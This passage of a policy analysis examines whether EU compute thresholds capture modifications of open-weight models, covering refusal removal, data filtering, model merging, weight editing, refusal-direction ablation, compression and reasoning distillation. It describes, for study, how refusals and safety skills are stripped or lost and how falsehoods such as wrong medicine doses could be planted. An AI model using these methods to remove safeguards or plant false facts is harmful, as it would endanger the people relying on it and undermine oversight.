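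### How dangerous is a model that no longer refuses?

OpenAI studied this question before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined a skilled attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars modifying one. They trained one version to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity.

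They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model already available. It scored below o3 in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

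The study is good evidence that losing refusals doesn't by itself make a model catastrophically dangerous. It also shows how much of a model's ability refusals can hide. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to reply, while the modified version did better than the human experts. Some of that gain came from new skill, but Wallace and colleagues attribute part of it to the model no longer refusing.

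At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, an attacker with $1 million could buy up to about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 27 times the Commission's fallback threshold for models without systemic risk. A regulator using that threshold might well notice an attacker who spent that much trying to add skills, but it would not notice someone who only removed the refusals, even though the resulting model might be nearly as useful for many purposes.

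OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its comparison may be unfair to gpt-oss in one respect and flatter it in another. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and made gpt-oss look like a larger addition to the existing risk than it was. But o3 was a convenient choice for comparison. When the study appeared, OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

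A bigger problem is that the result is out of date. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Even with a 12-month lag, the leading open models of December 2026 would match the closed models of December 2025, which came months after o3 and ChatGPT Agent. If open models' knowledge of biology has kept pace with their general ability, they have probably passed the level at which OpenAI began treating its own systems as High. The same ten-second run would then unlock much more dangerous abilities now than in 2025. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open model whose developer reported testing it under malicious fine-tuning before release.

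Some harms don't require a leading model. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Williams and colleagues found few documented harms from modification, but this is one. It depends on whether a model will produce the material, and a fairly ordinary model is capable enough. Limited ability does constrain the risk from biological weapons, but it does little to reduce this one.

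### Making harmful modification expensive

Defenders of a compute test could reply that this evidence describes current models, and that developers could build models that take far more training to misuse. Compute would then track the risk better, because a small training run would no longer be enough.

Most attempts to make refusals harder to remove add defences after the main training. Their developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred updates to the weights when other researchers test them. Methods that protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning have done better. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a method that preserves the model's internal signals for refusal kept more refusals than standard LoRA did across mathematics, medicine and general instructions, though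 the model improved slightly less on the task itself. Such a method could prevent many accidental losses of refusals, but a modifier who wants to remove them can choose not to use it.

Filtering the original training data is more promising, because a model can't reveal information it never learned. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, first removing documents related to biological threats from the data for some of the models. A list of suspect terms flagged about 8% of the documents in the main dataset. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, while a milder one had a small AI model review some of them and put back the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

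The filtered models performed much worse than the unfiltered one on the targeted biology and equally well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to this training, and resisted it more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid those added defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

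By the usual formula, training a model of this size on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The attack used roughly 3,000 times as many tokens as the 100 harmless examples that broke the Llama model's refusals, so filtering can greatly increase the compute needed for at least one kind of harmful modification. But 305 million tokens is still only about 0.055% of the original 550 billion, and the one-third threshold is 600 times higher. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of updates may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether finding suitable training text would be much of an obstacle.

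Later work suggests that filtering could become more effective in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model training on the filtered text would have needed about 7,000 times as much compute to predict medical text as well as an ordinary model, and this factor grew with scale. But a modifier could train directly on medical text, so the factor doesn't measure how much compute they would need.

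Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) expressed the loss in neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, as an equivalent cut in training compute. The cut was 67% for strict filtering of biology and 7% for weak filtering. It was 38% for an alternative method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model so that developers can remove it.

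OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's original training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a comparable one without this reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is much milder than trying to remove it all. But it suggests that partial filtering achieves little, since the remaining data may be enough for a model to learn from.

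People can also get around the filter without training the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the missing information, the models could use it to answer questions. An added defence reduced their ability to do this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Someone who can find the right documents may need the model's help less, but a model that can search the web and combine what it finds could still save a novice a good deal of work.

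Most importantly, filtering training data limits what a model knows but does little to protect its refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and does not give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It may also be hard to apply to cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing a filtered model's refusals would presumably still take seconds, and the model would then help with anything it did know.

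For subjects that developers can filter out of training data, a compute threshold would make more sense than it does now, but it would have to be far lower than a third of the original compute. A threshold of 0.055% of that compute would just barely cover the largest run in *Deep Ignorance*. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this would be about 8 billion tokens. It would also cover a publisher who trained the model on a large archive of old newspapers.

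## Changes that use almost no training compute: merging, weight edits and compression

Even a threshold of 0.055% of the original compute would apply only to people who train the model. Others change the weights with simple arithmetic. They combine the model with another one, overwrite a single fact, weaken the refusals directly, or store the weights less precisely to save memory. These changes use almost no training compute, but some alter behaviour as much as fine-tuning does.

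### How merging works

Fine-tuning raises some of a model's weights and lowers others. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the full list of these differences a task vector, and treats it as something that people can add to a model or subtract from it. A merge adds several at once. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, use a formula that, without its overall scaling factor, looks like this for two fine-tuned models:

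W(merged) = W₀ + α₁(W₁ − W₀) + α₂(W₂ − W₀)

W₀ is the original weights, W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models, and each α sets how much of a model's changes to add.

Suppose a toy model has three weights of 1.0, 2.0 and −1.0. A medical fine-tune changes them to 1.4, 2.0 and −1.2, and a legal fine-tune changes them to 0.8, 2.6 and −1.0. The medical differences are +0.4, 0 and −0.2, and the legal ones are −0.2, +0.6 and 0. With both α values at 0.5, the merge gives 1.1, 2.3 and −1.1, the average of the two fine-tunes. The two changes to the first weight partly cancel because they have opposite signs. Setting the medical α to −1 and the legal one to 0 would give 0.6, 2.0 and −0.8, a model moved away from what the medical training taught.

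The formula takes six operations per weight (two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions). Training takes the same number per weight for each token, so merging two fine-tuned models takes about as much arithmetic as training on a single token. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 4.2 × 10^11 operations. The one-third threshold is five trillion times higher.

The parents normally must descend from the same model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that two networks trained separately have their internal units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes parts that do different jobs. Fine-tuned versions of one model keep the order they started with. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent.

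### What merged models gain

Merging whatever public fine-tunes are available improves a model little. Hitit and colleagues took four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected 12 public fine-tunes of each, and merged them in groups of 2 to 12. Of six merging methods, only the simple formula above reliably beat the original model across 16 benchmarks, and its average gain was generally under 1%. More elaborate methods, which try to resolve conflicts between the fine-tunes, mostly did not notably improve the model.

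People can do better by choosing what to add. In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) started with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on the same school mathematics problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. They subtracted the fine-tuned version's weights from the reinforcement-learning version's and added the difference to the ordinary chat model. On a test of similar problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.1% to 47.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.3% to 58.9%. Subtracting the difference from the smaller model instead cut its score to 33.4%.

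Zbeeb and colleagues report gains of about 5 points when they also told the model to think step by step. But they give no score for the unmodified chat model with the same instruction, so the instruction may account for some of the gain. Their most striking result, a rise from 6.7% to 16.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, shrank to less than a point in the larger model, and each figure comes from a single run. The transfer seems real but modest. Still, adding the results of someone else's reinforcement learning to another model requires no further training.

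A much larger merge has been used in practice. The German firm TNG built a model called Chimera from two 671-billion-parameter models by the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, which reasons at length before answering, and V3-0324, which answers more directly. Both contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chimera takes these experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, without averaging any weights. Chimera performed about as well as R1 on the paper's benchmarks while writing about 40% fewer tokens. By late May 2025, one hosting service was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with it.

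Klagges and colleagues also averaged the two models in different proportions. General ability improved smoothly as R1's share grew, but R1's behavior of marking off its reasoning from its final answer appeared abruptly. It was generally absent until R1's share reached 50.4%, and usually present from that point on. A tiny change in the weights can therefore switch on a behavior, even though a 51% merge takes the same compute as a 50% merge.

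Merging may be a poor way to assemble an ability that depends on learning two things together. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied LoRA adapters (the small added matrices that LoRA trains) that answer questions about another model's internal activity. When the other model was hiding a secret word, an adapter trained on two such tasks at once uncovered it 23.7% of the time. No merge of two adapters trained on one task each did so more than 12.6% of the time. If dangerous skills work the same way, someone modifying a model couldn't always build them by merging harmless parts. However, this result covers only one unusual skill in one family of adapters.

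### What merged models inherit

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular methods of merging models transfer misalignment as well as expertise. How much of the misalignment survives depends heavily on the other model in the merge.

Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters that had learned to give bad medical advice or risky financial advice and had become broadly misaligned as a result. Merging two misaligned adapters kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment, whatever the proportions. Using the same arithmetic to merge a misaligned adapter with a harmless one in equal parts kept about 1%.

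Merging in the harmless adapter removed less of the behaviour the harmful adapter was trained on than of the broad misalignment. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a mix with 40% of the harmless adapter kept only 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà warn that someone who tested such a merge with general questions might think it safe when it still gave patients dangerous answers.

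Merging can also destroy a safety skill by accident. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request was. The merged models still refused 81–85% of attempts to trick them, compared with 88% for the refusing copy. But accuracy at grading harm on a four-level scale fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing. The refusing copy had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its weights had moved 4 to 5 times as far, so its changes outweighed the grading copy's.

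When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies 9,000 examples, the result came to depend heavily on the merging method. Merging the same two parents produced a model that refused 69.2% of the attacks with one method and 29.2% with another. The finding comes from a single small model, but it shows how a modifier could lose most of a model's refusals by picking a different option in a merging tool.

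Someone could also merge a chat model back towards its base model, the version that existed before instruction and safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tried this on two models. Both became less safe on a test of toxic language, while their scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly the same. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, but this doesn't apply when the base model is private. Even when the base model is public, a merged model that kept the chat model's helpfulness but lost some of its caution might be more useful to a criminal, because base models often follow instructions poorly.

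Merging can also restore safety lost during fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) does this by merging only the damaged layers with layers from a safety-trained model.

### Which figure should the one-third rule use for a merge?

The guidelines do not make clear whether the compute "used for the modification" includes any of the compute used to train the models being merged. The European Commission's annex counts that compute towards a finished model's cumulative total, but neither of its definitions of training compute is specific to modifications.

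Suppose someone merges the 70-billion-parameter model with a donor model that began as a copy of it. The table applies three possible readings to two donors, one trained on the 1,000 examples from the earlier calculation and the other on 6 trillion additional tokens.

| What counts as the modification | Donor with 1,000 examples | Donor with 6 trillion extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only new training by the person merging | 0%: not a provider | 0%: not a provider |
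| The donor's training since the two models diverged | 0.00002%: not a provider | 40%: provider |
| The donor's whole training history | 100%: provider | 140%: provider |

The last reading is hard to defend. Under it, averaging a model with an exact copy of itself would count as a modification using 100% of the original compute, even though the weights stay the same.

Adding the parents' compute histories together can also count the same training run twice. If both parents descend from the 70-billion-parameter model, double counting would wrongly put the merge above the threshold for systemic-risk models. Merging two such merges would double the cumulative total again. The sensible interpretation is to count a shared run once, but the annex doesn't cover shared ancestors, even though nearly all merged models have one.

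Counting only new training is the simplest option, and it fits the duty to summarise the training data, because a person who merges models has used none. However, it would let someone add the effect of 6 trillion tokens of training to a model by merging, without becoming a provider, even though the person who did that training would have become one.

The middle reading seems closest to the purpose of the rule, because it treats a change the same way whether the modifier trained it in or merged it in. But it is harder to apply. TNG, for example, would need to know how much compute DeepSeek used to turn the merged models' common ancestor into R1. The Commission's fallback thresholds don't solve this problem, because they help when the original model's compute is unknown, not the modification's. Under this reading, α also makes no difference, so adding 1% of a donor's changes would count as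 much as adding all of them.

One of the Commission's reasons for the rule is that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will change the risk. This reason supports covering at least some merges, whatever their compute, because a provider can hardly foresee every model that strangers might merge with its own. But a misaligned adapter is usually a small donor, so the rule would cover it only if read as counting the adapter's whole training history, and that reading would also cover every harmless merge.

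### Editing a single fact

Some edits aim to change one piece of a model's knowledge and nothing else. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence that a language model recalls facts about a subject in its middle layers, as it processes the last token of the subject's name. They treat one grid of weights in such a layer as a lookup table that takes in a pattern of activity representing the subject and returns a pattern representing what the model knows about it.

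To make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, they first record the input pattern for "Space Needle". They then search for an output pattern that leads the model to answer "Paris". Finally, they adjust the grid so that the first pattern produces the second, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. The adjustment is one column of numbers multiplied by one row:

W(edited) = W + uvᵀ

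This has the same form as the thinnest possible LoRA. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, u and v together hold 8,192 numbers.

The search for the output pattern needs some forward and backward passes, and a formula then sets the weights in one step. If the search took the equivalent of 25,000 training tokens, it would use about 10^16 FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter model, 200 million times less than the one-third threshold. A lawyer could dispute whether the search "directly" contributes to updating the weights, but the modification would fall below the threshold either way.

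Weight edits change a model's answers less reliably than early tests suggested. On a test of 10,000 facts, Meng and colleagues got the edited answer 99.8% of the time from GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that such tests were too easy. Many fed the model the correct words as it wrote its answer and cut the answer off at the right length, which hid later mistakes. Under realistic conditions, six editing methods corrected a Llama 2 chat model's wrong answers only 38.5% of the time on average. Meng and colleagues' method did better than most, at 58.5%, and the worst succeeded about 1% of the time.

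Yang and colleagues found that single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated facts, but after 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%. So editing is a plausible way to plant a few falsehoods, such as a wrong maximum dose for a common medicine, but current methods would be a poor way to teach a model a dangerous subject.

These edits can leave traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses their column-times-row structure to identify the edited layers. An inspector with access to the weights might therefore find a change that would not appear in a compute record.

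### Weakening refusals without training

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in the chat models they studied depend largely on a single direction, a pattern that can be strong or weak in the list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at each step. Altering the weights directly can therefore weaken the refusals without a training run. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compared a method of this kind with fine-tuning on six models and found that both substantially reduced refusals. Each method did more damage than the other on three of the models.

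Changes that use no training compute are a worse problem for a compute trigger than fine-tuning that uses very little. A regulator could in principle lower the threshold enough to cover a fine-tuning run with 100 examples, although that would also cover almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model. But no threshold above zero would cover a change that uses no training compute. A rule that applied to every alteration of the weights would cover it, but that rule would no longer be based on compute.

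The Commission's underlying standard could still cover such an edit, but someone would have to notice the edit first. A modifier who checked only the one-third rule would have no reason to report it.

As with fine-tuning, the danger depends on the knowledge already in the model, so filtering the training data would still help. But developers could no longer count on retraining's compute requirements to protect the refusals themselves.

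What counts as a modification also matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, as a technique applied to the surrounding system, not a change to the model. Under this classification, if one person stored a change in the weights and another used steering to produce similar behaviour, only the first would have modified the model.

### Quantisation and pruning

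Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, a weight of 0.73 becomes 0.7 and one of −0.28 becomes −0.3. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to 35 and leaves 16 possible codes for each weight. Pruning removes weights or larger parts of the network that seem to matter little, for instance by setting a weight of 0.04 to zero.

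Neither needs any training. Some methods run sample text through the model to decide what to round or remove, but processing a million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would take only 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, far too little to meet the one-third rule even if all of it counted. Any further training after compression would count as usual.

Pacchiardi and colleagues include both techniques among the alterations that affect a model's behaviour, and expect them to degrade performance in most cases, perhaps so much that the model can no longer handle a wide range of tasks. If so, a compute count of zero usually gives the right answer, because a model that has become worse at everything is rarely more dangerous. The Commission's underlying standard fits less well here, because a large loss of generality is also a significant change. Read literally, the standard could treat someone who had only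 weakened a model as a provider.

Compression could still raise risk if it damaged a model's refusals more than its knowledge. This is plausible because refusing depends on a balance between competing tendencies, and the Chimera experiments show that a small shift in the weights can make a previously absent behaviour appear. Testing is needed to find out how often ordinary compression has this effect, and the answer could differ between models and levels of precision.

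The effect on access is more certain. The 140-gigabyte version of the model needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the 35-gigabyte version fits easily on one. If the rounded model keeps most of its abilities, many more people can run it privately, including people who have already removed its refusals.

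## Adding reasoning skill with small sets of worked solutions

Removing refusals, merging models and rounding weights mostly rework what earlier training put into a model. In early 2025, several groups greatly improved models at competition mathematics by fine-tuning them on a thousand or fewer worked solutions. These results challenge the view of Pacchiardi and colleagues that skills are much harder to add than to remove, which would let a compute threshold at least catch the modifiers who add them.

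### How a model learns from another model's solutions

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, often checking steps or abandoning approaches that fail. Another model can be trained to do the same by distillation, which means fine-tuning it on the reasoning model's written working and answers to difficult questions. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the standard procedure.

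This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which penalises the student according to the probability p that it gave each token the teacher wrote:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the solution's t-th token. Suppose the teacher finished a calculation, wrote "Wait" and then found a mistake. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of 5%, the penalty for that token is 3.0. Raising the probability to 50% cuts the penalty to 0.7. Training on many examples like this makes the student more likely to stop and check its work on new problems.

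Writing out long reasoning helps a model because each extra token gives it another pass through its weights and a place to record an intermediate result. Each answer also takes more compute to generate, and a count of training compute does not include this.

### A thousand examples or fewer

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions, most of them mathematical, with solutions from a Google Gemini reasoning model. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

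On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software prevented it and inserted the word "Wait". Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that forcing a model to reason for longer doesn't raise its maximum performance the way reinforcement learning does. That may be right, but most of the AIME gain came from the fine-tuning.

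The training made five passes through 4.7 million tokens of examples, so it used 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7), or about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba trained the original models on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at this size. The fine-tuning used 1.3 millionths of that, and would have had to be about 255,000 times larger to meet the one-third rule. An estimate from the hardware, using the Commission's assumption that chips run at half their peak speed, gives 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The two estimates differ by much more than the Commission's 30% margin, presumably because the chips ran at less than half their peak speed, but both are tiny compared with the compute used for the original training.

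*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same chat model on 817 mathematics problems. The model's AIME score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its average across ten benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. Even if every example had reached the 16,384-token limit, one pass through the data would have taken only 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

The two teams' starting scores for the same model differ by 10 points, so small differences are weak evidence. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points, and scores also depend on how the testers sample the model's answers. Noise is still unlikely to explain a rise of 23 or 40 points.

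### Eight hundred thousand examples

DeepSeek used the same method on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six smaller models on 804,745 examples, about three-quarters of them reasoning problems with solutions generated during R1's training. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the training made two or three passes over them, or 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens.

For the 32-billion-parameter student, also a Qwen2.5 model, this took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The table compares this run with the two small ones and excludes results that use the "Wait" trick. It has no scores from before the run for DeepSeek's student, which started as the base version of Qwen2.5, before Alibaba trained it to chat.

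| Model | Examples | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | Share of original compute | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 0.00013% | 26.7% → 50.0% | 49.0% → 56.6% |
| LIMO | 817 | At most 2.6 × 10^18 per pass | At most 0.00007% per pass | 16.5% → 57.1% | 48.0% → 66.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 804,745 | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 0.05–0.07% | 72.6% | 62.1% |

DeepSeek's run was also too small to trigger the one-third rule, by a factor of at least 460. Even a threshold of 0.055%, just low enough to cover the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, might miss it, because the run's compute comes to 0.048% with two passes over the data and 0.072% with three.

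The extra compute may have improved scores less than the table suggests. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini solutions with ones from R1, keeping the same 1,000 questions. In their comparison, the new model, s1.1, scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, and DeepSeek's student scored 49.6%. The two were also within two points on GPQA Diamond and the 2024 AIME. On the latter, their comparison lists DeepSeek's student at 58.3%, while DeepSeek reported 72.6%. So DeepSeek's run used hundreds of times as much compute but produced roughly the same scores on these tests. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, whose examples also had to teach its student to hold a conversation, and it doesn't cover coding.

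### Why so few examples are enough

The model learns most of the mathematics before fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same number of parameters and the same design as the newer model, but Alibaba had trained it on less and poorer mathematical text. It scored 10.0% on the AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model. The two fine-tuning runs used about the same compute, so nearly all of the difference came from Alibaba's earlier training.

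The student's score also depends on which teacher model writes the solutions. With the same questions and the same student, switching from Gemini's solutions to R1's raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. Solutions from Claude 3.7, another capable model, worked less well than R1's, so a modifier can't choose a teacher by its general reputation alone.

Careful selection makes up for the small number of examples. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions. They removed badly formatted ones and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across subjects, favoring questions with long worked solutions. A thousand questions picked at random from the well-formatted ones gave an AIME score of 36.7%, and a thousand picked only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as the original model. Training on all 59,029 gave 53.3%, one problem better than the selected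 thousand, and took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

Training on more data can even make a model worse. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with shorter solutions, its average score fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. A regulator who ranked these runs by compute would have placed the one that lowered the score far above the one that raised it most.

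Experiments suggest that the student mainly learns a way of working, such as breaking a problem into steps and keeping a long derivation going, and applies it to knowledge it already has. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. They trained some students only on the 22,222 solutions that reached the right answer and others only on the 25,778 that didn't. Students trained on wrong solutions improved 94.7% as much on mathematics tests as those trained on right ones. Students also improved when they trained on problems they could already solve.

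This can be consistent with *LIMO*, in which training on the best-written solutions gave AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst. Ye and colleagues graded solutions on how well they were organised, explained and checked, so a solution could score well and still contain an arithmetic error. In *s1*, an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the training solutions correct.

Yu, Liang and colleagues also found that 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked as well as 16,000 problems with 4 attempts each. The set of solutions was still large, so this doesn't show that a few hundred examples are always enough. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough. It also describes one extreme experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially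 improved reasoning. According to the survey, researchers still disagree about whether such training creates ability or brings out ability the model already has.

### The compute that other people spent

Counting only the modifier's compute leaves out most of the compute behind these gains. R1 began as DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Turning it into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, including training an experimental predecessor and creating the examples later used for distillation. At half the H100's peak speed, that would be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

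Training the teacher therefore took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as the original training of Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter student used at most 0.04% of the combined total. For s1.1, which had the same teacher and a closely related starting model, the modifier's share was around a millionth.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a compute-heavy model explores and verifies, and the distilled model runs quickly. To test training without a teacher, DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for over 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, well below the 72.6% scored by the model distilled from R1. The distilled model could skip the search for good ways of reasoning because R1's training had already done it.

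Selecting the examples also takes compute. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts. If that model wrote 1,000 tokens on each of 10 million problems, a single round of attempts would take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 50 times as much as one pass of the fine-tuning. This compute doesn't directly update the student's weights, so the Commission's narrower count would leave it out. The next modifier doesn't have to repeat the selection, because both teams published their examples.

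EU rules don't count the compute used to train the teacher model, and counting it wouldn't make the test more accurate. R1's training took about three times the compute at which someone modifying Qwen2.5-32B becomes a provider. If all of it counted, a person who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a single R1 answer would cross the threshold, even if the answer were harmless. Dividing the teacher's compute among its student models would avoid this, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

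The training figure also omits the compute needed to run the model. The s1 model wrote about 7,000 tokens of working per AIME problem, which takes 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP at 2 operations per weight per token. Answering about 10,000 such problems would take more compute than the researchers used for fine-tuning.

### Where the gains are smaller

The largest gains are in mathematics and, with suitable examples, code. A program can check answers in these subjects, so modifiers can easily find good problems and measure progress. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics or code. Its smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. It had learned to work through contest problems without acquiring GPT-4o's knowledge of science. The survey by Yu and colleagues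 also cites work in which fine-tuning on mathematics made models worse at general tasks.

Small models benefit less reliably. DeepSeek's Qwen students scored 28.9% on the AIME at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. When the French company Mistral fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples, the model became brittle and wordy and sometimes failed to stop generating text, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). Mistral reduced the problem by training the model on a teacher's full set of probabilities for each token, which carries more information than the text alone. *MI-Distillation* (2026) suggests that long solutions are hard for small students to imitate, especially when the teacher's writing style is very different from theirs.

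Factors other than size also matter, though. In the experiments with right and wrong solutions, standard training on the right ones raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on tests of general knowledge, science and coding by 9.9 points. The same training raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as large, by only 6.5 points.

### Refusals and hazardous tasks

A model that reasons better could be more dangerous, but there is little evidence on this. Neither *s1* nor *LIMO* tested whether the fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests or whether it had become better at hazardous tasks.

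Training on these worked solutions might weaken a model's refusals, because each one pairs a request with a long, helpful answer. Guo and colleagues broke the refusals of two models with 100 similar examples, all harmless instructions. But their runs used shorter answers and smaller models, so the effect might differ.

DeepSeek's distilled models can't settle the question because five of the six began as models without chat or safety training, so they had few refusals to lose. They probably learned whatever refusals they do make from the training examples, and that learning may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model refused some requests depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. It suggests that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function.

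Training student models on a teacher model's refusals doesn't always help either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), this training made the students easier to trick into harmful answers and worse at school mathematics. Removing ambiguous refusals from the data made them safer.

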